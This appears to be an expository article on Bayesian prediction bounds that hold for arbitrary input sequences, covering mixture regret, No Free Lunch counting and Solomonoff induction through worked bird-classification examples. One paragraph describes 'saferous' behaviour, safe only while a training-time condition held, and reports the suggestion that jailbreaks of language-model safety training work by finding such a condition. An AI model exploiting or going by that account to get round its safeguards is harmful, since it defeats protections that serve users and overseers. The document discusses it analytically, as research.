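# Bayesian prediction bounds without i.i.d. data, and what they guarantee when inputs shift

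## Why do most guarantees for learning assume i.i.d. data?

In supervised learning, a program receives examples, each an input with its label, and then predicts the labels of further inputs. The input might be a photograph and the label the kind of animal in it. Learning theory provides guarantees for such programs, in the form of mathematical bounds on how often, or how badly, they will err. Most of these guarantees assume i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) data, which means that every example, in training and in later use, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Photographs from a new camera or a new country can break that assumption. Bayesian learners average over many candidate explanations of the labels and reweight them as each label arrives. They have a different kind of bound, which holds for any sequence of inputs and depends on the weights the learner started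 with.

### A learner with three hypotheses

Suppose a program must label photographs of birds "water bird" or "land bird". Image classifiers often separate the two by the water in the background, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, so the task is familiar in research on shifting data. Write μ(y|x) for the labelling rule, the probability of label y given input x. The rule is probabilistic because whoever labels the photographs makes mistakes. A hypothesis is a candidate for this rule, and the program has only three. The feet rule gives "water bird" probability 0.9 if the bird has webbed feet and 0.1 if not. The background rule gives it 0.9 if there is water in the background and 0.1 if not. The coin rule gives it 0.5 for every photograph.

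Before any label arrives, the learner needs a weight for each hypothesis. These weights are the prior; let them be 1/2 for the feet rule and 1/4 for each of the others. To predict, the learner averages the hypotheses by weight, and the result is the Bayes mixture:

ξ(y|x) = Σ w(h) · h(y|x), summed over all hypotheses h

For a web-footed bird on a lake, the mixture gives "water bird" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the label is then revealed to be "water bird", Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that label, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights, called the posterior, are about 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16. The mixture uses them for the next photograph, and the update repeats after each label.

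Log loss scores each prediction: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurred, in bits. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.32 bits, and one of 0.01 would have cost 6.6. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since even a forecaster who knew μ could not foresee the labelling mistakes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence isolates the rest. It is the expected log loss of the mixture minus the expected log loss of μ itself:

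D(μ‖ξ) = Σ μ(y|x) · log₂ [ μ(y|x) / ξ(y|x) ], summed over the labels y

If the feet rule is true, the expected loss on the first photograph is 0.522 bits for the mixture and 0.469 bits for μ, so the divergence is 0.053 bits. The divergence is zero only where the mixture and μ agree exactly. A problem is realizable if its true labelling rule is among the hypotheses, as it is here, and this is a strong condition. Gelman and Shalizi (2011) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that every model used in social science is false, and they count the prior as part of the model.

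Suppose the learner then sees ten photographs, each showing either a web-footed bird on water or a bird without webbed feet in a wood, and every label agrees with both the feet rule and the background rule. The coin rule's weight drops below 0.001. On another photograph of the same sort, the divergence from μ is about a millionth of a bit, so by any ordinary test the learner has finished learning. But the feet rule still has twice the weight of the background rule, as it did at the start, because the two rules gave every label the same probability. An eleventh photograph shows a web-footed bird in a wood. The mixture gives "water bird" a probability of 0.63, and the divergence rises to 0.27 bits. If the prior had instead favoured the background rule two to one, the log loss on the first ten labels would have been the same, but the mixture would have given "water bird" a probability of 0.37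 on the eleventh photograph.

### What the assumption buys

Under the i.i.d. assumption the eleventh photograph is no great worry. If birds out of their usual setting were common, ten draws would probably have included one, and if they are rare, mistakes on them add little to the average. Classical learning theory turns this into a bound. Take one hypothesis, chosen in advance, and score each guess 0 if right and 1 if wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, caps the probability that the hypothesis's true error rate exceeds its average on m training examples by more than ε:

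probability ≤ exp(−2mε²)

With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.1, that chance is about two in a billion. But a learner picks its hypothesis after looking at the sample, so it may pick one that did well there only by luck. We therefore bound the chance that any hypothesis in the class got that lucky, which is at most the chance for a single hypothesis multiplied by the number of hypotheses. For a class of 130,321, it is still under three in 10,000. This simultaneous control of a whole class is called uniform convergence, and most guarantees rely on it to use average error on the sample in place of average error on future inputs.

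Independence makes the chance errors in a sample cancel. A thousand copies of one photograph are not independent, and they provide no more evidence than one copy. Identical distribution makes the sample average an estimate of the average over future inputs. It also keeps unseen inputs unimportant. If only 19 inputs exist, all equally likely, then after 100 draws the chance that the next one is new is under half a percent, so a learner that memorises its examples will do well even without a prior preference for one kind of rule over another.

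Without identical distributions, the step fails, however large the sample. If the feet rule is true, a program that guesses by background alone errs on 10% of training photographs like the first ten. If half the photographs in later use show birds out of their usual setting, it errs on 10% of one half and 90% of the other, for an overall error rate of 50%. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the training distribution, but it does not bound the error on the new one. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, gives the case of a network trained on pictures of animals outdoors and then used on pictures taken indoors. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in neural networks, has difficulty with that case because its main theorems assume i.i.d. inputs. Bushnaq explains that under this assumption two networks count as similar enough if they agree on average over the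 training distribution, whereas without it they must agree on every input the learner might encounter.

### Input shift and rule change

In the bird example, the inputs changed but the labelling rule did not. This is input shift, which many authors call covariate shift. In the opposite case, the rule changes, so the same input now has different label probabilities. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example of each. A given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either of two social platforms, even though the platforms carry different mixes of posts. A given news article, however, is local news for one paper and world news for another. Failures caused by a change in the rule are also common in practice. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that new concepts can make a model fail catastrophically because its predictions rely on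 the i.i.d. hypothesis.

Some changes look like input shift but also change the labelling rule μ(y|x). Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy ones, and an epidemic raises the infected share of the population from 1% to 20%. The symptom rates in each group stay the same, but the probability that a person with the symptom is infected, which is μ(y|x) here, rises from 8% to 69%. A bound that assumes a constant labelling rule therefore no longer applies to a learner that observes only the symptom.

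There is a deeper difficulty, which Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, bring out. They start from a known bound for two-way classification, which has this form:

error in deployment ≤ error in training + distance between the two input distributions + average disagreement between the two labelling rules

Under pure input shift, the last term should be zero. But training data determine the training-time rule only where training inputs occur. If deployment inputs fall outside that region, the rule is undefined there, so the disagreement can take any value and no sample can estimate it. Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing each training input with nearby deployment inputs and comparing labels within the pairs. Their error bound requires the hypothesis and the loss to change only gradually between neighbouring points. This is reasonable for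 many problems, but it is an assumption about the hypothesis that does not come from the data.

So the claim that the rule has stayed the same is a stipulation when inputs are of a wholly new kind. Bayesian bounds of the type Bushnaq derives explicitly assume that one rule μ, defined on every possible input, produces all the labels, both in training and afterwards.

### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

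Textbooks often describe the classical bounds as distribution-free, meaning that they hold for every distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, gives the same bound whichever distribution the photographs come from, so nobody needs to know which one it is. But the classical bounds still assume that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution and that future inputs will come from it too.

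"Distribution-free" has a stronger meaning in the work on Bayesian prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues use it for guarantees that hold for every individual sequence of observations, including one chosen by an adversary. Bushnaq's guarantee is slightly weaker, because it assumes the labels come from a rule μ and bounds the expected loss, averaged over the labels μ might produce. The inputs can still be anything, in any order, so they may depend on each other or switch without warning from lakes to woods.

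A guarantee that holds for every sequence cannot ensure a low error rate, because some sequences are too unpredictable for any learner. It can limit the learner's total log loss relative to that of one fixed hypothesis on the same sequence, but only if the learner keeps receiving labels and updating on them.

### No Free Lunch, by counting

No Free Lunch theorems establish how much a learner can know about unfamiliar inputs if it starts with no preferences. Ebtekar and colleagues present a version whose proof is a simple counting argument.

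Suppose a learner must predict f(0) for a function f that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. The learner has observed that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19¹⁹ such functions, and 19¹⁶ of them, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations. Each of the 19 possible values of f(0) is shared by 19¹⁵ of these, or about 15 quintillion. A Bayesian whose prior gives every function the same weight must therefore give each value a probability of 1/19, just as before the first observation. That learner's log loss on each unseen number is log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits, however many others it has already seen.

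The same argument works for any number of inputs and labels. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and k^(n−m−1) of them give a particular label to a particular unseen input, so the ratio is always 1/k. This result is not limited to Bayesians. Ebtekar and colleagues also consider a statistician who draws functions at random from those that fit the data and tests each on some held-out numbers until one passes. On every number outside both the data and the test, the function that passes is still right one time in nineteen.

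Most people would answer that f(0) = 0, because f₁(x) = x fits the data and looks right. But so does this function, with arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 18:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

The polynomial f₂ matches all three observations and gives f₂(0) = 9. The sizes of the families give no ground for preferring a straight line to f₂, because f₂ belongs to both a large family and a small one. The large one is the 130,321 cubic polynomials modulo 19, which are enough to fit three points by accident, while there are only 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that f₂ also belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members too, though they concede that they built this family from f₂. Subtler measures of size, such as Rademacher complexity, don't favor the straight lines either. Rademacher complexity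 measures how well a class of functions can fit random plus and minus signs. It stays the same if one adds a fixed function to every member of the class, and adding x³ − 4x² to every straight line produces the family built from f₂. When the data are i.i.d., a small class keeps training error close to future error, but whether that error is low depends on having picked the right small class.

A prior makes the choice explicit. Suppose the learner gives half the weight to the straight lines and half to the rigged family, spread evenly within each. After three observations, only one function in each family still fits, f₁ and f₂, so the learner assigns probability one half to f(0) = 0 and one half to f(0) = 9. If the straight lines had started with nine tenths of the weight, f(0) = 0 would get probability 0.9. As with the birds, the data do not change the ratio that the prior set between the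 remaining candidates.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience alone cannot supply the prior, even if straight lines have fit past problems well. The same counting argument applies when each past problem is treated as a single observation in a larger problem. If all sequences of problems have equal weight, the past ones carry no information about the next. In their evolutionary example, each creature in an infinite population computes one function and survives a day only if it answers that day's number correctly. The numbers 4, 8 and 11 come up on the first three days. If the population began as an even mix of all functions, the survivors do no better than chance on a new number on day four.

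People and machines plainly do learn, and nobody's actual prior is uniform over all functions, so the counting argument doesn't imply that learning fails. Under i.i.d. sampling, success can come largely from the data, because the inputs that matter keep appearing. For inputs unlike any in training, any guarantee has to depend on how much weight the prior gave to the true rule or something close to it. This dependence can matter in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" as safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E held throughout an AI system's training, the training responses were saferous as well as safe, and the two labels differ only once E stops holding. The researchers suggest that most techniques for getting around a language model's safety training amount to finding such an E.

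Guarantees of this kind are much older than the neural networks people now apply them to. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces the idea that forecasters come to agree as data accumulate to Bruno de Finetti in 1937, and names a 1962 paper by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins as apparently the first general theorem. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains the theorem using two observers with different priors who watch the same data indefinitely. If the first observer gives positive probability to every event that the second does, their forecasts of the entire future converge with probability one according to the second observer. The theorem doesn't require i.i.d. data, but it sets no limit on how long convergence takes. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) also points out that, under its Bayesian interpretation, the theorem concerns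 only a Bayesian's own beliefs. Ray Solomonoff proposed a Bayes mixture over all computer programs in 1964 and published convergence results for it in 1978. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, set out the "prequential" approach to statistics, which judges a forecaster by the sequence of forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. Bushnaq's post of September 2025 applied the same style of argument to neural networks, with a prior over weights instead of programs and no condition on where the inputs come from.

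## How can total error be bounded for any sequence of inputs?

The learner in the bird example predicts each label, sees the true one and reweights its three rules. Its total log loss on any sequence of photographs is at most one bit more than the feet rule's. This holds for photographs of any kind, in any order, because the proof compares the two totals on each sequence separately. Solomonoff's 1978 convergence results rest on essentially the same argument.

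### The derivation

Inputs x₁, …, xₙ arrive one at a time, and the learner sees each label before the next input. Write w(h) for the prior weight of hypothesis h and wₜ(h) for its weight after t labels. On input t the learner predicts with the mixture ξₜ, which uses the weights left by the first t − 1 labels. Bayes' rule then gives the new weights:

wₜ(h) = wₜ₋₁(h) · h(yₜ|xₜ) / ξₜ(yₜ|xₜ)

After n labels, the weight of h has picked up one such factor for each label:

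wₙ(h) = w(h) · [h(y₁|x₁) ⋯ h(yₙ|xₙ)] / [ξ₁(y₁|x₁) ⋯ ξₙ(yₙ|xₙ)]

The weights wₙ(h) sum to one. Summing both sides over all hypotheses and multiplying by the denominator therefore gives

ξ₁(y₁|x₁) ⋯ ξₙ(yₙ|xₙ) = Σ w(h) · h(y₁|x₁) ⋯ h(yₙ|xₙ), summed over all hypotheses h

So the mixture's successive probabilities multiply to a prior-weighted sum. No term in that sum is negative, so the whole is at least as large as any one term. Pick any hypothesis g as the comparator:

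ξ₁(y₁|x₁) ⋯ ξₙ(yₙ|xₙ) ≥ w(g) · g(y₁|x₁) ⋯ g(yₙ|xₙ)

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm turns the products into sums and reverses the inequality:

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of g + log₂(1/w(g))

The learner's regret against g, meaning its total log loss minus that of g, is therefore at most log₂(1/w(g)) on every sequence.

The argument requires the learner to update on every label because the weight of h must gain one factor per label. If the learner skipped an update, its next prediction would use the wrong weights, and the product of its predictions would no longer equal the sum. The argument therefore does not apply to the later predictions of a network frozen after training. *Batch Learning Equals Online Learning in Bayesian Supervised Learning* (Lê, 2026) proves in great generality that updating label by label gives the same posterior as processing all the labels at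 once. Its proof requires the labels to be conditionally independent given the inputs and the hypothesis, but they need not be identically distributed.

The derivation uses no distribution over inputs. Each input x appears only as something that every hypothesis conditions on. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter treats the inputs as fixed "oracles or spectators" and concludes that the bounds hold for each individual input sequence. In *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, Kakade and Ng let an adversary choose the labels as well. The inequality still holds, but if no hypothesis fits the adversary's labels, the comparator's loss will be large and the guarantee will be weak.

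The formula for wₙ(h) also gives the exact regret, log₂(wₙ(g)/w(g)), which is the number of times the comparator's weight has doubled since the start. In the bird example, with the web-footed bird in the wood labelled "water bird", the mixture's total loss over the eleven photographs is 2.59 bits and the feet rule's is 1.67, so the regret is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. The feet rule's weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.95. The total loss doesn't depend on the order of the photographs, because each term of the sum is a product. If the bird in the wood had come first, the loss on it would have been 0.74 bits instead of 0.66, and the loss on the other ten photographs would have been lower by the same amount.

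### If one of the hypotheses is true

Suppose the problem is realizable, with μ among the hypotheses at prior weight w. Take μ itself as the comparator. The divergence D(μ‖ξₜ) on input t is the expected extra log loss of the mixture over μ on that input, so the divergences add up, in expectation, to the expected regret. The regret never exceeds log₂(1/w), and neither does its average:

expected value of D(μ‖ξ₁) + … + D(μ‖ξₙ) ≤ log₂(1/w)

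Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives this proof line by line. The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so it also bounds the total over an infinite sequence. Whoever picks the inputs may see all the earlier labels first, as long as μ then generates the next label.

The feet rule has weight 1/2, so the limit is one bit. The bird in the wood produced a divergence of 0.27 bits, so the learner should expect fewer than four divergences of that size in total.

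A bound on log loss also implies bounds on less severe measures of error, such as squared error. Hutter shows that the squared difference between the probabilities that μ and the mixture give a label, summed over the labels, is never more than the divergence in nats (the natural-logarithm unit; one bit is 0.693 nats). For two labels this is a standard inequality. He extends it to more labels by pooling them into two groups, those to which the mixture gives less probability than μ does and the rest. Pooling never raises the divergence or lowers the squared error, so the two-label inequality implies the general one. The total expected squared error is therefore at most ln(1/w). In the bird example, the mixture's probability for "water bird" is off by 0.1 or more on fewer than 35 photographs in expectation.

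Even when the expected total error is bounded, rare runs could have much larger totals. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) reports a bound on the probability of such runs for a related measure, the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The probability that its total exceeds ln(1/w) by c or more is at most e^(−c/2), which is less than 1% for c = 10.

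### 1,024 rules, ten bits, ten mistakes

The counting is easiest when every rule assigns its labels with certainty. Suppose there are ten species of bird and the learner has no idea which are water birds. A rule assigns one of the two labels to each species, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. One of them is true, and the learner starts with weight 1/1,024 on each.

Each label sets the weight of the rules that disagree with it to zero and leaves the remaining rules equally weighted. The mixture's probability for a label is therefore the share of remaining rules that predict it. If the first label leaves 512 of the 1,024 rules and the second leaves 256, the product of the mixture's probabilities is 512/1,024 × 256/512 = 256/1,024. The same cancellation occurs in a sequence of any length, so the product is always the number of remaining rules divided by 1,024. The true rule is never eliminated,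 so the product is at least 1/1,024 and the total log loss is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

Suppose the learner always guesses the label it considers more probable. If the guess is wrong, the learner gave the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the mistake adds at least one bit to its total loss. Because the total is at most 10 bits, the learner can make at most 10 mistakes, however many photographs it sees.

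No method of guessing can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes. An adversary can show one bird of each species and each time reveal the label that the learner did not guess. Some rule fits all ten labels because the class contains every combination. Hutter uses this argument to show that log₂ of the number of rules is the best possible bound for equally weighted deterministic rules. A learner can do better on average by guessing at random with the mixture's probabilities. Its error probabilities add up to at most ln(1/w), so its expected number of mistakes is below seven on any sequence fixed in advance.

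Unequal weights lower the limit for some rules and raise it for others. If one favoured rule gets half the weight, its limit falls from 10 bits to 1, while the limit for each of the other 1,023 rises to about 11. This trade is worthwhile if the favoured rule has any real chance of being true. Hutter proves that any predictor with a lower expected log loss than the mixture under one hypothesis must have a higher one under another. Kolmogorov complexity is one proposed way to decide which rules deserve extra weight.

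When labels are noisy, even someone who knows μ makes mistakes, and the question is how many more the mixture makes. If E is the expected number for the informed guesser, Hutter's bound on the excess is

extra mistakes ≤ S + √(4ES + S²), where S ≤ ln(1/w)

The feet rule errs on 100 photographs in 1,000 on average, so the mixture should err on at most 117, or 17 more. The limit on extra mistakes grows with the square root of E, so they become a vanishing fraction of the total as E grows. For the birds, this limit is looser than necessary. Hutter shows that if μ always stays at least ε from one half, the extra mistakes total no more than ln(1/w)/ε². The feet rule's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so ε = 0.4 and the limit is about 4.3 extra mistakes over any number of photographs.

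### Comparison with a whole distribution of hypotheses

Using a single rule as the comparator can make the bound larger than necessary. If only four of the ten species ever appear, the labels for the other six don't matter. Then 64 rules make the same correct predictions, and the learner doesn't need to single out the true one. With a continuous range of hypotheses, each one has prior weight zero, so log₂(1/w) is infinite.

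The remedy is to compare the mixture with a distribution Q over hypotheses. Imagine drawing one hypothesis from Q at the start and using it throughout; its expected total loss is the Q-average loss. The general bound is

total log loss of the mixture ≤ Q-average total log loss + KL(Q‖prior)

where KL(Q‖prior) is the divergence of Q from the prior, the sum of Q(h) · log₂[Q(h)/w(h)]. Kakade and Ng derive it in much the same way as the single-comparator bound. The mixture's regret against each h is log₂(wₙ(h)/w(h)), and averaging this over Q gives KL(Q‖prior) − KL(Q‖posterior). A divergence is never negative, so dropping the second term can only raise the total. If Q puts all its weight on g, the penalty is log₂(1/w(g)) again. If Q spreads its weight evenly over the 64 rules, the Q-average loss is zero and the penalty is log₂(1,024/64) = 4 bits, one for each species that appeared.

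Nobody has to choose Q in advance, or at all. It exists only in the analysis, so we may pick whichever Q gives the smallest limit after seeing the data. Kakade and Ng do this for logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of input features into a probability. Their prior on the d weights is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance ν², and Q is a narrower Gaussian around the comparator's weights θ. A narrow Q has an average loss close to that of θ but lies far from the prior, whereas a wide one is cheap but predicts worse. At the best width, for inputs of length at most 1, they get (in nats)

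mixture loss ≤ loss of θ + |θ|²/(2ν²) + (d/2) · ln(1 + nν²/d)

With ten weights, ν = 1 and |θ|² = 10, the penalty is 28 nats after a thousand examples and 63 after a million. For a continuous class, the penalty therefore keeps growing, but only logarithmically in n, and the bound holds even if an adversary chooses every example.

Banerjee (2006), in *On Bayesian Bounds*, found a second proof, which also isolates the role of the i.i.d. assumption. It starts from an inequality that holds for any function φ of the hypotheses, in nats:

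Q-average of φ ≤ KL(Q‖prior) + ln(prior-average of e^φ)

If φ(h) is minus the total log loss of h, the last term is minus the mixture's loss, and the bound follows. The same inequality yields the PAC-Bayesian bounds of classical learning theory, which use the errors on a training sample to bound future error rates. In those bounds, φ measures the gap between a hypothesis's error rate on the sample and its true error rate. Bounding the last term then takes a separate argument about how often that gap is large, which requires independent draws from one distribution. The log-loss bound doesn't need this argument because it only concerns losses on the labels that arrived.

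### How much error, but not when

Suppose the first million photographs all show the same species. The learner incurs a loss of one bit on the first label and none on the other 999,999. When a second species appears, the learner's prediction is again no better than a coin toss, and eight more species are still to come. The bound holds throughout. A million near-perfect predictions show that the learner has mastered the inputs it has seen, but the bound still allows nine more bits of loss, which can occur whenever new species appear.

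This learner's probability of one half reveals its uncertainty, but a learner with a different prior can be confident and wrong. For example, a learner might consider just two rules, a false one with prior weight 1,023/1,024 and a true one with 1/1,024, which agree on the first million inputs and disagree on the next. On that next input, it gives the wrong label a probability of 99.9% and loses all 10 bits that the bound allows. The false rule then has weight zero, so the learner makes no more mistakes, but a 10-bit limit is little help where a single error can be disastrous.

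Assumptions about the data can also give a bound on the error at each observation. For classes of i.i.d. hypotheses, Hutter bounds the expected squared Hellinger distance at the nth observation by a quantity proportional to 1/n. No such rate can hold for arbitrary inputs, because an adversary can always delay the informative ones.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, under which forecasts of the entire future merge, gives no rate of merging either. It requires absolute continuity, meaning that any event to which the learner assigns probability zero must also have true probability zero. A Bayes mixture that includes μ meets this condition because it gives every event at least w times the probability that μ does. Hutter calls this dominance "a strong form of absolute continuity". It is stronger because it provides the number w, which absolute continuity alone does not, and the limit of log₂(1/w)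 comes from that number.

However, the theorem requires more than good next-step prediction, as an example from Hutter's 2007 paper shows. A learner assumes that each raven is black with some unknown probability θ and spreads its prior evenly over θ from 0 to 1. In fact, all ravens are black. After n black ravens, the learner gives the next one a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of being black, which tends to 1. But its probability that every future raven will be black stays at zero, however many black ravens it sees. Absolute continuity fails, and the learner's predictions about the whole future never merge with the truth. Its total log loss is log₂(n+1), which reaches 10 bits at the 1,023rd raven and grows without limit. Moving half the prior weight onto θ = 1 fixes both problems. The total loss then stays below one bit, and after n black ravens the probability that all the rest are black is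 (n+1)/(n+2).

### Decisions with other costs

People usually want predictions to act on, and their losses rarely resemble log loss. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.3 in sunshine and 0.1 in rain, while the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The best policy is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. The learner applies this policy using the mixture's probability of rain, and we compare its losses with those of someone who uses the true probability.

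If every loss lies between 0 and 1, and L is the informed person's total expected loss, then

extra loss ≤ D + √(4LD + D²), where D ≤ ln(1/w)

This limit has the same form as the one on extra mistakes. Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted theories of the weather, one of them true, and the informed person loses 0.1 a day on average. Over 1,000 days, the learner could lose up to 60 more than the informed person's 100, which is a weak guarantee. Over 100,000 days, the limit is 534 on top of 10,000, or about 5%. The loss for a given choice and outcome may also change from day to day or depend on what has happened so far, and Hutter rescales any other bounded range of losses to fit. But he assumes that the choice doesn't affect what comes next, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

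For bets, the same bound can also give a number of rounds after which the learner should expect to be in profit. In an example from Hutter's *Optimality* paper, a dealer throws one of two dice, chosen each round by a hidden rule. One die has two black faces and four white, and the other has four black and two white. A bet costs $3 and returns $5 if the colour is right, so a player who knew the rule would make 33 cents a round on average. If the learner has 1,024 equally weighted theories of the rule and one is true, Hutter's formula puts it in expected profit after about 2,290 rounds. The formula can give this number because the informed player's expected profit is the same in every round, whereas a sequence of photographs need not have any such regularity.

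These limits for general losses, unlike the regret bound for log loss, take μ to be one of the hypotheses. A neighbouring field, prediction with expert advice, does without that condition by changing the update. After each round the learner multiplies each predictor's weight by β raised to the power of that predictor's loss, for some β between 0 and 1. Banerjee shows that on any sequence of losses between 0 and 1,

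(1 − β) · learner's loss ≤ ln(1/β) · Q-average loss + KL(Q‖prior)

with the divergence in nats. For 1,024 equally weighted predictors and β = 1/2, the learner loses at most 1.39 times as much as the best predictor, plus 13.9. Setting β = 0.9 brings the multiplier down to 1.05 but raises the added constant to 69.

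## What does a prior over all computer programs add?

The regret bound log₂(1/w(g)) holds for every set of hypotheses and every prior, so it doesn't help in choosing them. Solomonoff proposed using every computer program as a hypothesis and halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length, a method now known as Solomonoff induction. A learner with this prior has finite regret against any rule a computer can compute, and small regret if the rule has a short program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare the method's place in inductive reasoning to that of set theory in mathematics. But no computer can run it, and philosophers dispute whether its preference for short programs is justified.

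### Weighting programs by length

Program lengths only make sense relative to a machine. Fix a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. The Kolmogorov complexity K(h) of a hypothesis h is the length in bits of the shortest program for h on that machine. Solomonoff induction is the Bayes mixture over all programs that output probabilities, with prior weights

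w(h) = 2^(−K(h))

These weights sum to at most one if no program is the opening part of another. If we choose each bit by tossing a coin, the tosses spell out a given 200-bit program with probability 2^(−200), which is its weight. Any sequence of tosses can begin with at most one program, so these probabilities total at most one.

The prior can also be defined by feeding the coin tosses to the machine. The prior probability of a sequence is then the chance that the machine's output begins with it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat the two definitions as equivalent, although the resulting probabilities can differ somewhat.

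If the true labelling rule μ is computable, its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), and the bound for realizable problems becomes

expected total divergence from μ ≤ K(μ)

If a 200-bit program computes the rule, the learner's expected extra log loss is at most 200 bits, however many labels arrive. Leike and Hutter note that if a program determines every symbol of a sequence, the number of wrong guesses is also at most K, the length in bits of the shortest such program.

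Suppose there are 1,000 species of bird instead of ten. Equal weights on all 2^1,000 rules give a limit of 1,000 bits, one per species. If each input describes the bird and a 200-bit program can sort the species by their feet, the universal prior reduces the limit for that rule to 200 bits. A rule with no pattern needs a program that lists all 1,000 labels, so its limit rises slightly, to 1,000 bits plus the length of the instructions for reading the list. More generally, Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the total log loss on any sequence of n bits is at most n plus a constant, so the learner never does much worse than it would by assigning probability 1/2 to each bit.

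### What the machine constant hides

A rule with a 200-bit program on machine A may need a longer one on machine B. But B is universal, so it can run a program that imitates A, and therefore

K on B ≤ K on A + length of a simulator of A on B

If a program that simulates machine A on machine B takes 3,000 bits, any rule that takes 200 bits on A takes at most 3,200 on B. The simulator's length is the same for every rule and dataset. This result, the invariance theorem, means that changing machines raises the limit on total error by only a constant. Averaged over a million labels, 3,000 bits is 0.003 bits per label.

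The constant has no upper limit, however. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the order of the choices matters. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as the data grow. But if the data are fixed first, as they are for anyone learning from one particular dataset, the complexities can differ by any amount depending on which machines are picked.

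### Why no computer can run it

Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can run every program in parallel and add up their contributions as they appear, so its estimate of a sequence's prior probability rises towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two estimates, and the ratio can move up or down. It converges, but there is no general way to tell when it is close to its limit.

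No computable learner can guarantee low regret against every computable program. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable learner, there is a program that calculates the learner's probabilities at each step and outputs a label to which the learner gave at most one half. The learner loses at least one bit on every label, while the program, used as a comparator, loses nothing. After a million labels, the learner's regret is therefore at least a million bits. Ebtekar and colleagues add that the program needs only about as much time as the learner.

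So a computable learner can't have a finite regret bound against every computable rule. Sterkenburg considers whether a universal method could both learn every computable pattern and be computable, and concludes that none can. Solomonoff induction learns every computable pattern but isn't computable. The recipe still produces a sequence on which Solomonoff induction fails, but no program can generate that sequence.

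### Predicting the inputs, or taking them as given

Solomonoff induction in its usual form predicts one sequence of symbols. We could apply it to the birds by alternating photographs and labels in one sequence, but the learner would then be predicting pixels as well as labels. The bound would require a computable source for the whole sequence, and K would include the complexity of whatever chooses the photographs.

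In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider a program that learns to read characters from images. It is reasonable to expect a fairly simple pattern that leads from each image to its character, but much less reasonable to expect that a simple, or even computable, distribution generates the images.

The regret bound for individual sequences needs no such distribution, but it limits only the combined loss on inputs and labels. A comparator might treat every bit of the photographs as a coin toss and predict every label perfectly. If the mixture's loss on the photographs is 100 bits lower than this comparator's, its loss on the labels can be 100 bits higher without violating the bound. As the sequence gets longer, the mixture's advantage on the photographs can grow without limit, and so can the loss on the labels that the bound permits.

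Lattimore and colleagues study the simplest case, a sequence in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A person would soon spot this pattern, but Solomonoff induction fails to learn the even bits for some sequences of this kind. This failure comes from programs that stop printing. Their weight supports neither 0 nor 1 as the next bit, so the two predicted probabilities add up to less than one. Solomonoff also proposed a normalised version, which rescales the two probabilities to sum to one, and this version does learn the even bits.

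The researchers prove this for any computable sub-pattern. Suppose a program either predicts the next bit or abstains, is right whenever it predicts, and predicts infinitely often. Then, on the bits it predicts, the normalised learner's probability for the correct value tends to one. The program must always halt, even when it abstains, and the researchers suspect that the theorem fails without some such condition. The question had been open for six years, and the answer surprised them because normalisation had made no difference to other results in the field. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it requires a sub-pattern without exceptions, so it doesn't cover noisy labels.

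Treating the inputs as side information gives a stronger result with a simpler proof. Every program reads the input before it predicts, and only the loss on the labels counts. The inputs then add nothing to the bound, and the usual derivation applies unchanged.

### A uniform prior that still favours short programs

Bushnaq sets this up in detail. Inputs are finite strings of bits, and each label is 0 or 1. The hypotheses are all the bit strings of one fixed length T, read as programs. For each input, a short fixed routine copies the input onto the machine's working memory, resets the machine and starts the program. The program's output gives the probability that the label is 1. If some program of at most T bits computes the true rule μ, Bushnaq's first bound is

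expected total log loss of the mixture ≤ K(μ) + expected total log loss of μ

As before, the inputs can be anything, in any order.

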